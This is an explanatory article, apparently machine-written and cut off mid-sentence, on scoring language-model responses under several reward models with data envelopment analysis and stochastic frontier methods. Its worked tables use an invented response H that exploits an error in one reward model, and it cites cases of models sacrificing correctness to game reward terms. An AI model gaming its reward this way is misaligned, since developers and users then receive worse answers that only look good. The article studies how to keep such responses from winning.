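# Scoring AI outputs under several reward models with data envelopment analysis and stochastic frontiers

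## Combining several reward scores without fixed weights

Data envelopment analysis and stochastic frontier analysis are the two standard methods economists use to compare firms, hospitals and schools with the best practice in the data. Both estimate a boundary of what the best of a set of comparable units achieve, then score each unit by its distance from that boundary. Data envelopment analysis can also combine several results without fixing in advance how much each is worth relative to the others.

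People who build language models face a similar problem. A developer may want to pick the best of several responses that a model gives to one prompt, or to train the model to give better ones. For both tasks, developers usually use a reward model, which gives each response a number. A developer with one reward model can pick the response with the highest number, but combining several requires someone to decide how much a point on one scale is worth on another, and often nobody can defend that decision. Frontier methods are a candidate for scoring responses in that situation.

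### What a reward model measures

A reward model's number is meant to predict how good people would judge the response. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single score, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. They then fit it to pairwise comparisons, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams, links the scores r₁ and r₂ to the choice:

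P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the two responses have equal scores, the probability that response 1 is preferred is 50%. If response 1 leads by one point, the probability is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. To do this, the developer treats the preferred response in each pair as response 1 and minimises the negative logarithm of the probability, averaged over all pairs.

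The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability. The zero point is arbitrary, and an output that scores 8 is not necessarily twice as good as one that scores 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

The data behind the scores are also sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public arena that used more than 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 language models. A typical reward model has about half as many comparisons as responses, because each response is compared only once. The network therefore has to generalise from features of the text, and where it generalises badly, it makes errors that can be exploited to raise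 a response's score. Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. This holds for a single reward model, but not when a developer adds the scores of two.

### Six responses and a weighted sum

This example uses six invented responses to one prompt, scored by two reward models. Response H is not a good response, but it scores high through reward hacking, by exploiting an error in reward model 1. It could be a long, padded answer, for instance, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a bias towards length among the known limits of Bradley-Terry reward models.

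The common way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. The last three columns give R for three pairs of weights.

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | R at 0.3 / 0.7 | R at 0.5 / 0.5 | R at 0.7 / 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
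| H | 10 | 1 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

C ranks first when the weight on reward 1 is below 0.4, B ranks first between 0.4 and 5/9 (about 0.56), and H, the hacked response, ranks first above 5/9. A developer who starts from equal weights and slightly increases the weight on reward 1 can therefore end up choosing H. Across the three columns, H moves from last place to first. A never ranks first, but it would if H were removed and the weight on reward 1 were above 0.6.

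The scales matter as much as the weights. Squaring each score from model 1 and dividing by 10 leaves that model's ranking of the six responses unchanged, but at equal weights H now leads with 5.5 and B follows with 4.8. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies its two rewards instead of adding them, partly to avoid mismatched scales and having to tune weights.

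Users are one possible source of defensible weights, but they differ. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) points out that training settles on one set of weights over helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness and style, while the right trade-off varies with the user, the context and the time. If the best response under the trained weights is not the best under a user's own weights, a model trained hard to produce it will serve that user worse than a system that chooses among responses after training.

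Weights can also be chosen by trial and error, but a weight in a training reward is evidently a poor guide to how much of a quality the trained model will have. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that gave syntactic quality 60% of the reward weight. Syntactic quality scored 0.662, compared with 0.926 under a reward without that emphasis. Weighting failed completely with Llama and only partly steered Qwen2.5, sometimes in an unintended direction.

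Another weakness of a weighted sum is that, whatever the positive weights, a high score on one reward can always offset a low score on another. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) objects that the sum hides critically low scores and keeps rewarding improvements where a response is already more than good enough. H shows both faults at equal weights, since its 10 on one scale brings it level with A and C despite its 1 on the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning in practice, describes a reward with five terms, only one of them for correctness. The other four added to the reward whether or not the answer was correct, and the model learned to sacrifice correctness to score higher on them.

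One option is to keep the scores separate. *DoubtBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models react to prompts that express doubt, publishes a scorecard on the grounds that a weighted average of its components would impose an unsupported value judgement. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but someone who has to send one response to a user still needs a way to rank the candidates.

### Trade-off or error

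Reward models can disagree because they measure different qualities or because at least one of them is wrong, and most of what follows depends on which explanation is correct.

Suppose model 1 scores helpfulness and model 2 harmlessness. Then A is the more helpful response and C the more harmless one, and all four scores may be right. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives an example with a request for sexually explicit writing. A model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness refused outright. One trained with equal weights also declined to write explicit content but offered a romantic scene instead. Which answer is better depends on what one wants from the system. The choice of weights can change the scores widely. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026), changing the preference weight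 moved one model's average helpfulness score by 1.931 and its harmlessness score by 1.982.

Suppose instead that both models predict the same thing, such as overall helpfulness, and differ only in how their developers trained them. Each response then has one true quality, and if the two scales are comparable, a nine-point gap between H's scores means that at least one model has made a large error. The sensible aim is to estimate that true quality. *DMoERM* (2024) describes two common ways to do so with an ensemble of reward models, which are to take the mean score or, more pessimistically, the lowest.

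Averaging works to the extent that the errors are independent, because independent errors cancel. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), which pools marks from three language models, restates an old result from forecasting that the gain from any rule of combination is limited by how far the judges' errors are uncorrelated. Reward models often have a good deal in common. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a system for making chat characters engaging, uses two models of the same preference to guard against reward hacking, one that scores responses singly and one that compares them in pairs. Both started from the same Llama 3.1 70B weights and learned from the same preference data, so they probably make some of the same errors.

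The distinction matters for frontier methods because data envelopment analysis scores each unit under the weights most favourable to it. This credits a response for excelling in one respect when the rewards measure different qualities, but it can credit the largest error when they measure the same quality. The weights most favourable to H put everything on reward 1, whose score for H is wrong. H is a plausible case. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that drawing more responses to a prompt raises the chance that at least one is correct, and also the chance that one exploits the reward model.

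Real collections of reward models tend to mix the two situations. For example, a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model measure different things, and each also makes errors.

### Dominance and the frontier

Some comparisons need no weights. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and strictly better on at least one. B, with (6, 6), dominates D, with (5, 4), and E, with (4, 5). Any weighted sum with positive weights ranks B above both. No response dominates A, B, C or H, because each scores higher than any given rival on at least one reward.

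Dominance alone settles only two of the 15 pairs that the six responses form. It can do better on real data. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, studied tool-calling responses that an earlier training method had discarded because they were above the group average on one reward and below it on another. With two rewards, 88.42% of these were clearly better or worse than at least one other response in their group, and with three rewards 86.67% were. But a group may contain no dominance at all, as would be the case for A, B, C and H without D and E. In one of the training methods that *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compares, such a group contributes nothing.

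*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) ranks outputs coarsely, in layers. Undominated outputs get rank 1, outputs dominated only by rank-1 outputs get rank 2, and so on. In this example, A, B, C and H get rank 1, and D and E get rank 2. The hacked response shares the top rank with B, and adding more rewards would tend to put even more responses in that rank.

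We can also measure each output's distance from the frontier. On a plot with reward 1 on the horizontal axis and reward 2 on the vertical axis, C is at the upper left, B in the middle, A lower and to the right, and H at the far right near the bottom. Each point matches or beats every combination of scores in the rectangle below and to the left of it. Together, these rectangles cover an area that economists call the free disposal hull. Its outer edge is the frontier, a staircase with corners at C, B, A and H. D and E lie inside the hull.

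Data envelopment analysis bounds the same points with straight lines from C to B to H. Where reward 1 is 8, this boundary has a height of 3.5. A, at 3, falls just inside it, which is why no weights put A first. Whether A counts as best practice depends on whether one accepts the point (8, 3.5), an equal mixture of B and H that no response has achieved. Simar and Wilson (2026), in *Nonparametric Models of Production*, regard the convexity behind such mixtures as a strong assumption that users should test. With either boundary, a unit's frontier score is 1 on the boundary and lower the further inside it lies.

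### Two methods from economics

The economist Michael Farrell introduced the idea of measuring distance from observed best practice in 1957 and applied it to American agriculture. When he presented the paper, a discussant named Hoffman suggested using linear programming, then a new technique, for the calculations (Førsund, 2015, *Economic Perspectives on DEA*). Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, gave the method its standard form for several outputs. Their example compared schools in a federal programme on pupils' arithmetic, attitudes and motor skills, which, like reward scores, have no market price. Each school received the weights most favourable to it, provided that no school scored above 1 under those weights.

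Two teams on different continents introduced stochastic frontier analysis a year earlier. Kumbhakar and Lovell (2000), in *Stochastic Frontier Analysis*, date Meeusen and van den Broeck's paper to June 1977 and Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt's (1977), *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, to a month later. Aigner and colleagues complained that existing frontiers were extremely sensitive to outliers and made a farmer who lost a crop to drought look inefficient rather than unlucky.

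Data envelopment analysis builds its frontier from the observed units without assuming a formula for its shape, and counts the whole gap between a unit and the frontier as shortfall. Stochastic frontier analysis assumes a formula for the frontier and distributions for the errors, and uses them to split the gap into random noise and one-sided shortfall.

Researchers have already applied data envelopment analysis to AI, though to whole models or organisations. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compared 318 language models on price and quality and found two on the frontier, both from the vendor Liquid at $0.01 per million tokens. All the other models were therefore measured against two very cheap ones, and the average score was 0.087. Those low prices are real, whereas the extreme unit in a set of reward scores may be H.

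*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) scores organisations with the benefit-of-the-doubt model, a version of data envelopment analysis that has no real inputs and combines several indicators into one number. The paper's reason is that there is no principled basis for fixing the weights in advance, which would also apply to rewards. But letting the weights vary can distort the scores. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), a comparison of language models' energy and water use, scores every model under its peers' weights as well as its own, because a model's own best weights sometimes inflate its result. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), which combines the estimated utilities of several people affected by a plan, weights that changed from candidate to candidate made the reward drift even when the estimates stayed the same. Fixing the weights for each query removed that drift but required choosing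 them.

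## Choosing what to compare and against what

Calculating a frontier score requires deciding which units to compare, what counts as their inputs and outputs, and which other units supply the frontier. With reward scores, these choices largely determine what the final number means. *Pitfalls and protocols in DEA* (Dyson, Allen and colleagues, 2001) discusses them among the practical difficulties of data envelopment analysis, along with how to measure and weight the variables.

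### The unit

The unit could be a single response, a model's average over many prompts, or a training checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved partway through training. A developer choosing one answer to send to a user needs scores for single responses. Averages are more useful for deciding which model to deploy. They are less noisy because errors on different prompts partly cancel, but they hide individual failures. If a model produces something like H on one prompt in twenty, those responses will barely affect its average.

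Averages make the mixtures in data envelopment analysis more believable. If one model averages (6, 6), like B, and another averages (10, 1), like H, a developer can get the mixture (8, 3.5), which no single response achieved, as an average by sending a random half of the prompts to each model.

*CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of using a language model to solve programming-contest problems. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, CodeSim solved 40.1% of the problems at $0.0150 each, Reflexion solved 37.1% at $0.0068, and the paper's own method, CP-Agent, solved 48.5% at $0.0354. A user could match CodeSim's 40.1% at an expected cost of $0.0143 per problem by sending 26% of problems to CP-Agent and the rest to Reflexion. CodeSim's frontier score is therefore 0.0143/0.0150, or about 0.95.

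Checkpoints are harder to interpret. Training pushes rewards up, so late checkpoints tend to be on the frontier whether the model has improved or has learned to exploit a reward model. Successive checkpoints also depend on each other, while the statistical theory that Simar and Wilson survey assumes independent draws from one population. Responses sampled separately from one model for one prompt fit that assumption well, probably better than most firms do.

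As of December 2026, no published study seems to score single responses under several reward models with either frontier method. Searches of preprints found only studies of whole models or of methods for using them. The searches covered data envelopment analysis better than stochastic frontier analysis and could have missed studies that use other terms.

Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis*, knew of no earlier work that applied the method to language models. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of a frontier from Farrell but calculated it as a simple minimum cost. They also cite stochastic frontier analysis, but the randomness in their framework is in whether an attempt succeeds, and they do not separate noise from shortfall. The table shows the design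 of these studies and two discussed earlier.

| Study | Units | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 24 configurations of 14 models | Logarithm of parameter count; training time | Average score on nine language tasks; processing speed |
| Erol and colleagues | 10 models | Expected cost of an attempt | Probability of a correct answer |
| *How Hungry is AI?* | 27 models | Energy per query; four data-centre factors | One index of benchmark scores |
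| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | 318 models | Price | Quality score |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 methods on each of 3 models | Cost per problem | Share of problems solved |

### Inputs

The simplest choice is to give every response an input of 1, as the benefit-of-the-doubt model does. The frontier score then measures only how close a response's rewards come to the best combinations in the data. Responses B, C and H score 1, and A scores 0.96.

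With a real input, such as tokens or dollars, the score measures output relative to the resources a unit used. It depends heavily on how the analyst expects output to grow with input. Zhou and colleagues first assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that a unit with twice the inputs should produce twice the outputs. Under this assumption, GloVe-50, a small set of word vectors with a simple classifier on top, had a frontier score of 1 despite averaging only 0.408 on the language tasks. RoBERTa, a much larger network, averaged 0.830 at its best setting but had a frontier score of 0.501. Zhou and colleagues then allowed variable returns, which don't require large and small units to have the same ratio of output to input, and RoBERTa's score rose to 1.

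An input can also dominate the ranking if it varies far more than the outputs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* assumes constant returns and uses prices that range over a factor of 15,000. Changing the quality scores by 20% did not alter its ranking. The paper reports this as a robustness check, but it may only mean that the ranking is close to a ranking by price. If every quality score changed by the same percentage, the ranking would have to stay the same under constant returns.

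The same could happen with response length. Suppose D is 100 tokens long and the other five responses are 250 tokens each. Per 100 tokens, D has rewards of 5 and 4, while B has 2.4 and 2.4. With constant returns, D alone now determines the frontier and B scores 0.6, although B is better than D on both rewards. That might suit someone who cares a lot about brevity, but not someone who wants the best answer.

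With variable returns, B goes back to 1, but D keeps its score of 1 because a unit with less input than any other is always on a variable-returns frontier. A one-word refusal would get the top score for the same reason. The unit with the highest value on any output is also on the frontier, however much input it uses.

In *CP-AGENT*, the proposed method, CP-Agent, was on the variable-returns frontier for all three language models. It also solved the most problems with each model, so it would have been on that frontier at any price. With GPT-4o, it solved only one more problem than Reflexion, out of 167. Under constant returns, the DeepSeek figures give CP-Agent a score of 0.06. The plain model scores 1, having solved 25.8% of the problems at about a tenth of a cent each.

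A constant input seems the best default for choosing among responses to one prompt. The developer has already paid for all the candidates, so their cost is no reason to prefer one over another. Cost matters more when comparing models. Length can still matter to the reader, but the analysis can account for it in other ways.

### Outputs

A reward can serve as an output only if a higher score is better. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, describes multi-objective reward models, which score a response separately on qualities such as correctness, readability and verbosity. If a developer entered the verbosity score as an output, the longest response would be on the frontier because of its length.

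Several reward models may also measure the same thing. Adding an exact copy of a reward model does not affect the scores in data envelopment analysis, because splitting a weight between two identical columns has the same effect as putting it all on one. But it can distort a simple average, which counts the copied model twice. The averages of A, B, C and H were originally within half a point of each other. If a developer adds a copy of model 1 and averages the three columns, H rises to 7.0, ahead of A at 6.3 and B at 6.0.

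Near-copies of a reward model are a problem for the frontier too. Suppose model 3 gives the same scores as model 1 on every response except A, which it scores 9 instead of 8. The two models' scores have a correlation of 0.99. With models 1 and 2 alone, no weights put A first. Adding model 3 moves A onto the frontier, because weights of 0 on model 1, 0.75 on model 2 and 1 on model 3 give A 11.25, against 10.75 for H and 10.5 for B.

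Adding an output can never lower a response's score, because the weights can always be chosen to give the new output a weight of zero. Each extra reward model is therefore another chance for an error to raise a score. A high correlation between two reward models doesn't rule this out, because the disagreements that matter may be confined to a few responses near the frontier.

A developer could instead average the models that are meant to measure the same quality and enter the result as one output, provided their scales are comparable. In this example, averaging models 1 and 3 gives A a score of 8.5. That halves the difference, which is still just enough to put A on the frontier. Averaging brings back fixed weights, but weights between two estimates of helpfulness are easier to defend than weights between helpfulness and harmlessness. *How Hungry is AI?* fixes the weights between different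 abilities as well. Its only output is an index with half the weight on knowledge and reasoning, a quarter on mathematics and a quarter on coding, so data envelopment analysis cannot change how those abilities trade off.

A small group of responses can also support only a limited number of outputs. Zhou and colleagues had over 100 metrics to choose from but used two inputs and two outputs, because with too many variables nearly every unit ends up on the frontier. They cite a rule of thumb that there should be at least twice as many units as inputs and outputs combined. The six responses, with two rewards and a constant input, just meet this rule, but half of them are still on the frontier, so I would treat the rule as a bare minimum.

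### The reference set

The reference set is the group of responses that determines the frontier. Responses to a single prompt are comparable, but there are few of them. Including responses to other prompts makes the set larger, but the prompts differ in difficulty.

Suppose the best achievable response to a second, harder prompt scores (4, 4). Its frontier score is 1 when compared only with other responses to that prompt. If the developer pools it with the six responses to the easier prompt, the response's score falls to 0.67 because B, at (6, 6), beats it on both rewards. Training on the pooled score would penalise the model for receiving a harder prompt.

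Reward model training makes pooling even riskier. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, and it could differ between prompts because training compares only responses to the same prompt. Scores may still be roughly comparable across prompts, since one network produces them all, but the training objective does not ensure this.

Erol and colleagues avoid pooling by calculating a frontier for each problem and then averaging across problems. They define cost-of-pass as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs $0.40 on average. The frontier for each problem is the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models and a human expert.

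The results show why problems of different difficulty should be kept apart, as the model that cost less on easy problems cost more on hard ones. When the only options were one model and the expert, the average cost on two-digit additions was $0.000048 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $0.019 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, it was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and $2.85 with o1.

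If a reference set contains only a model's own responses to one prompt, at least one response always gets a frontier score of 1, even if all of them are bad. A developer could address this by adding a trusted human answer to each set. A bad group of responses would then score low, provided that the reward models score the human answer higher. Adding responses from other models would also enlarge the set without mixing prompts. Erol and colleagues use a human expert in a similar way. They assume that a qualified expert nearly always succeeds, so the frontier cost stays finite when every model fails.

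### Conditional frontiers

Economists have the same difficulty when weather, geography or ownership affects what a firm can produce. Their answer is a conditional frontier, which compares a unit only with what is possible under its own conditions. If Z stands for the conditions, the relevant set is

Ψᶻ = {(x, y) : inputs x can produce outputs y when Z = z}

and the unit's score is its distance from the boundary of Ψᶻ. In practice the analyst estimates that boundary from units whose conditions are close to z. When a condition is discrete, each value forms its own group, and Simar and Wilson suggest merging some groups if they are too small to give meaningful estimates. Prompts fit this case. A separate frontier for each prompt is a conditional frontier with the prompt as the condition, and a developer with too few responses per prompt could merge prompts of similar type and difficulty.

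Whether it is safe to pool responses to different prompts depends on how the prompts differ. If responses to two prompts can reach the same rewards but the model rarely reaches them on one prompt, pooling is appropriate, because responses to the other prompt show what is possible. If the attainable rewards differ, a pooled score has, according to Simar and Wilson, no particular economic or statistical meaning. The assumption that the attainable rewards are the same is called separability, and Simar and Wilson report that tests often reject it.

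An analyst can also treat a doubtful input as a condition. Four of the five inputs in *How Hungry is AI?* describe the data centre's energy overhead, water use and carbon emissions per unit of energy, which the paper assigns by host and region. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.058, against 0.886 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 used about ten times as much energy on a medium-length query, but its score also reflects average figures for Chinese data centres. Including the data-centre factors is reasonable for judging a model as deployed. To judge the model alone, an analyst could treat them as conditions and compare models run in similar data centres.

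Length could be a condition in the same way. The developer would compare H with other long responses instead of giving short responses credit for using fewer tokens, but this would need many more responses. For a continuous condition such as length, the analyst has to choose how close two responses' values must be for them to be compared. With the usual method, the number of useful observations grows only in proportion to n^(4/(4+d)), where n is the sample size and d is the number of conditions. Ignoring constants, 10,000 responses give about 1,600 useful observations with one condition and 100 with four. With 16 responses to a prompt, even one condition reduces the number to about nine, and sampling error affects any reference set that small.

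## Computing scores with data envelopment analysis

When the input is constant, a developer can use the benefit-of-the-doubt model to score the responses to a prompt. Economists use this model mostly to rank countries on several indicators. Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2008), in *‘Benefit of the doubt’ composite indicators*, build it in three steps, which also work for responses and rewards.

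### From a weighted sum to a score

The model divides an output's weighted sum of rewards by the benchmark's weighted sum. If B is the benchmark and the two rewards have equal weights, D scores 4.5/6.0, or 0.75.

The next step is to choose the benchmark, which is the response in the reference set with the highest weighted sum. The benchmark can therefore change with the weights. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the benchmark is H, and D scores 4.7/7.3, or 0.64.

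Finally, the model chooses the weights. It does this separately for each response and picks the weights that make the ratio as high as possible. Let y stand for a response's rewards, w for the weights and w·y for the weighted sum. The score of response o is then

score(o) = max over w ≥ 0 of [ w·yₒ / max over j of w·yⱼ ]

where j runs over the whole reference set, including o. No response can score above 1, because its own sum is one of those in the denominator.

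With two rewards, we can find the scores by hand. As the weight on reward 1 rises from 0 to 1, the leader changes from C to B at 0.4 and from B to H at 5/9. Between these weights the leader stays the same, and the ratio of any other response's weighted sum to the leader's either only rises or only falls. Each response's highest ratio therefore occurs at a weight of 0, 0.4, 5/9 or 1. The table gives each response's ratio at those four weights.

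| Response | Weights 0 / 1 | Weights 0.4 / 0.6 | Weights 5/9 / 4/9 | Weights 1 / 0 | Frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.833 | 0.963 | 0.800 | 0.963 |
| B | 0.750 | 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.870 | 0.300 | 1 |
| D | 0.500 | 0.733 | 0.759 | 0.500 | 0.759 |
| E | 0.625 | 0.767 | 0.741 | 0.400 | 0.767 |
| H | 0.125 | 0.767 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

D and E have mirrored rewards, (5, 4) and (4, 5), but E scores slightly higher only because the hacked response, H, pushes the frontier out on D's side. Without H, D and E would both score 0.767 and A would score 1. H gets the top score itself and also slightly lowers the scores of A and D.

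### The linear program and its dual

The ratio is awkward to compute because its denominator contains a maximum. But multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so we can scale them until the leader's weighted sum is exactly 1. The problem then becomes a linear program:

maximise w·yₒ
subject to w·yⱼ ≤ 1 for every response j in the reference set, and w ≥ 0

For D, this means maximising 5w₁ + 4w₂ under six constraints, one for each response. The two that matter are those for B and H:

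6w₁ + 6w₂ ≤ 1
10w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1

At the optimum both constraints hold with equality, which gives w₁ = 5/54 and w₂ = 4/54. The weights are in the ratio 1.25 to 1, the same as 5/9 to 4/9 in the table. D's score is (5 × 5 + 4 × 4)/54 = 41/54, or 0.759.

Each response needs its own program, but the programs are small. Cherchye and colleagues note that a spreadsheet solver can handle them. *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (Bolós, Benítez and Coll-Serrano, 2022) describes a package for the statistics language R that sets up and solves the programs from a table of data.

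Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual finds a mixture of responses:

minimise Σ λⱼ
subject to Σ λⱼyⱼ ≥ yₒ on every reward, and λⱼ ≥ 0

The number λⱼ is the amount of response j in the mixture. The dual finds the smallest total amount that matches response o on every reward. For D, the mixture is 6/54 of H and 35/54 of B. Together they provide (60 + 210)/54 = 5 on reward 1 and (6 + 210)/54 = 4 on reward 2, which are D's rewards. The total is 41/54, which equals D's score.

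This agreement also proves that the score is correct. For any w and λ that satisfy the constraints,

w·yₒ ≤ Σ λⱼ(w·yⱼ) ≤ Σ λⱼ

Any such weights therefore give a lower limit on the score, and any such mixture gives an upper limit. For D both limits are 41/54, so no other weights or mixture can give a tighter limit.

If we scale up the amounts until they add up to 1, the mixture is about 15% H and 85% B. Its rewards are 6.59 and 5.27, which are D's rewards divided by 0.759. Economists often treat the units in such a mixture as role models for the unit being scored. This can be a mistake with rewards, because part of D's target comes from the hacked response. B alone would be a better role model, since it beats D on both rewards.

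### Returns to scale

In the dual, the two assumptions about returns to scale differ only in the sum allowed for the amounts λⱼ, which can be anything under constant returns but must be 1 under variable returns. Under variable returns, a unit is therefore compared only with weighted averages of other units, not with scaled-up or scaled-down copies of them.

The difference vanishes with a constant input, provided that the analyst measures how far outputs could rise. This is the output-oriented version of the model:

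maximise η
subject to Σ λⱼxⱼ ≤ xₒ, Σ λⱼyⱼ ≥ ηyₒ, and λⱼ ≥ 0

If every input is 1, the first constraint becomes Σ λⱼ ≤ 1. If the best amounts add up to less than 1, the analyst can increase any of them until the total is 1 without lowering the mixture's rewards, provided no reward is negative. Requiring a total of exactly 1 therefore does not change η, so both assumptions give the same value. For D, η is 54/41, or about 1.32, so its rewards would have to rise by about 32% to reach the frontier. The frontier score is 1/η.

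*Radial Data Envelopment Analysis models without inputs or without outputs* (1999) established this equivalence and showed that the constant-returns model is meaningless without an input. Without one, the model could scale up any response's rewards indefinitely; the constant input of 1 prevents this.

By default, the R package that Bolós and colleagues describe measures how far inputs could fall. If a developer selects variable returns and keeps that default, all six responses will score 1, because every average of responses has an input of exactly 1 and no reduction is possible. *Tricks with the BoD model* (Ravanos and Karagiannis, 2020) accordingly matches the benefit-of-the-doubt model to variable returns only in the output-oriented version.

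### The case for flexible weights

Proponents mainly argue that nobody can blame a low score on unfair weights. Cherchye and colleagues point out that any weights other than the model's would leave a country worse off relative to the rest. If a country scores below 1, some other country does better even under the weights that suit the first one best. This matters when scoring governments, which might dispute the result. The European Commission has used the method to assess member states' progress on the Lisbon objectives.

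For responses, a low score is more informative than a high one. D's score of 0.759 means that, whatever non-negative weights a user prefers, some response has a weighted sum at least 32% higher than D's. Users who disagree about the weights can still agree to reject D, if they trust the rewards. A score of 1 means only that a response comes first, or ties for first, under at least one set of weights, which may be a set no user would choose.

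Another advantage is that the units of measurement do not matter. If a developer multiplies every score from reward model 1 by 10, dividing each response's weight on that reward by 10 keeps the weighted sum the same. Cherchye and colleagues conclude that analysts can skip normalising the indicators, a step that can otherwise change a ranking. Developers therefore avoid an arbitrary choice about how to scale each reward, although adding a constant to a reward does change the final scores.

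Cherchye and colleagues also give a reason for favouring each unit's strengths. They take a country's good relative performance on an indicator as evidence that its government gives that goal priority. If so, fixed weights would penalise the country for pursuing its own aims successfully. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to responses, because a high score on reward 1, even if it is right, doesn't show what the user wants. The developer has to justify the flexible weights in some other way, such as by showing that users value the rewards differently.

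### One high reward is enough

Like H, any response with the highest score in the reference set on some reward has a frontier score of 1, provided that highest score is positive. If the highest score is M, a weight of 1/M on that reward and 0 on the others makes every response's weighted sum equal to its score on that reward divided by M. These sums are at most 1, so the weights satisfy the constraints. The sum for the highest-scoring response is M/M = 1, which is the maximum the constraints allow.

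The proof doesn't use the other rewards, so H would still score 1 if model 2 had given it 0 instead of 1. With eight reward models and 16 responses, up to half the responses could reach the frontier this way even if no two tied for a maximum. The proof does rely on the constant input. With price as an input and constant returns, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* gives OpenAI a score of 0.12 and Anthropic 0.04, which it attributes to premium pricing rather than inferior technology.

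Such scores are common in practice. Ravanos and Karagiannis recalculated the United Nations' index of e-government, which averages indicators of online services, telecommunications and human capital. Monaco ranks 31st with equal weights, but with flexible weights it scores 1 because of its telecommunications alone and ties with the United Kingdom, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. For about four-fifths of the countries, all the weight falls on a single indicator.

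In *The Token Efficiency Index*, seven of 39 organisations score 1, several of them with nearly all their weight on one metric. The ranking correlates at only 0.14 with the equal-weight ranking. One organisation, which reused cached tokens well but relied heavily on expensive models, rises from 34th place to second. A user who considers both habits important might reasonably object. Analysts usually respond to this problem by restricting the weights.

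Even a dominated response can score 1. Suppose a seventh response, G, has rewards of (10, 0). H dominates it, but both have the highest value on reward 1, so both score 1. Bolós and colleagues call such units weakly efficient. A unit is fully efficient only if it can score 1 with a positive weight on every input and output.

A common way to exclude weakly efficient units is to replace the lower limit of 0 on the weights with a tiny positive number. In an example with 15 large companies, Bolós and colleagues set this number to one-millionth. Walmart's score fell from 1 to 0.482, and General Motors and Ford got no score because no weights satisfied the constraints. One-millionth was too large for data in which a single company had 709,000 employees. Reward scores are usually much smaller numbers, so the same limit would probably do little harm, but it would again make the results depend on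 the units of measurement.

Adding a trusted human answer to the reference set can make scores depend even more on single rewards. Ravanos and Karagiannis prove that if one unit is the best on every indicator, every other unit's score is its highest ratio to that unit on any indicator. Suppose the human answer has rewards of (12, 10). H then scores 10/12, or 0.83, followed by C at 0.80, A at 0.67 and B at 0.60. B was on the frontier without the human answer, but its balanced rewards no longer raise its score.

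The model does not penalize imbalance between indicators. Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, classify it as a way of choosing weights, because the score is still a weighted sum once the weights are known. Flexible weights therefore keep a weakness of the ordinary weighted sum, which is that one indicator can make up for another. The rate is fixed along each straight edge of the frontier. Between B and H, for example, four more points on reward 1 make up for five fewer on reward 2.

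The geometric mean of two rewards is the square root of their product, and it penalises imbalance. It gives B 6.0, A and C 4.9, D and E 4.5, and H 3.2. The geometric mean's ranking also stays the same if a developer multiplies all of one model's scores by a positive constant, so this property alone is not a reason to prefer data envelopment analysis. However, the geometric mean fixes the relative importance of the rewards in advance.

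### Mixtures and the free disposal hull

Response A scores below 1 although no other response dominates it. The dual compares it with a mixture of about 58% H and 42% B, which has rewards of 8.31 and 3.12, against A's 8 and 3. This comparison assumes convexity, meaning that if two combinations of rewards are possible, so is any weighted average of them.

The free disposal hull drops this assumption and compares a response only with actual responses. In the dual, one λⱼ must be 1 and all the others 0. For positive rewards, the formula in Simar and Wilson then gives

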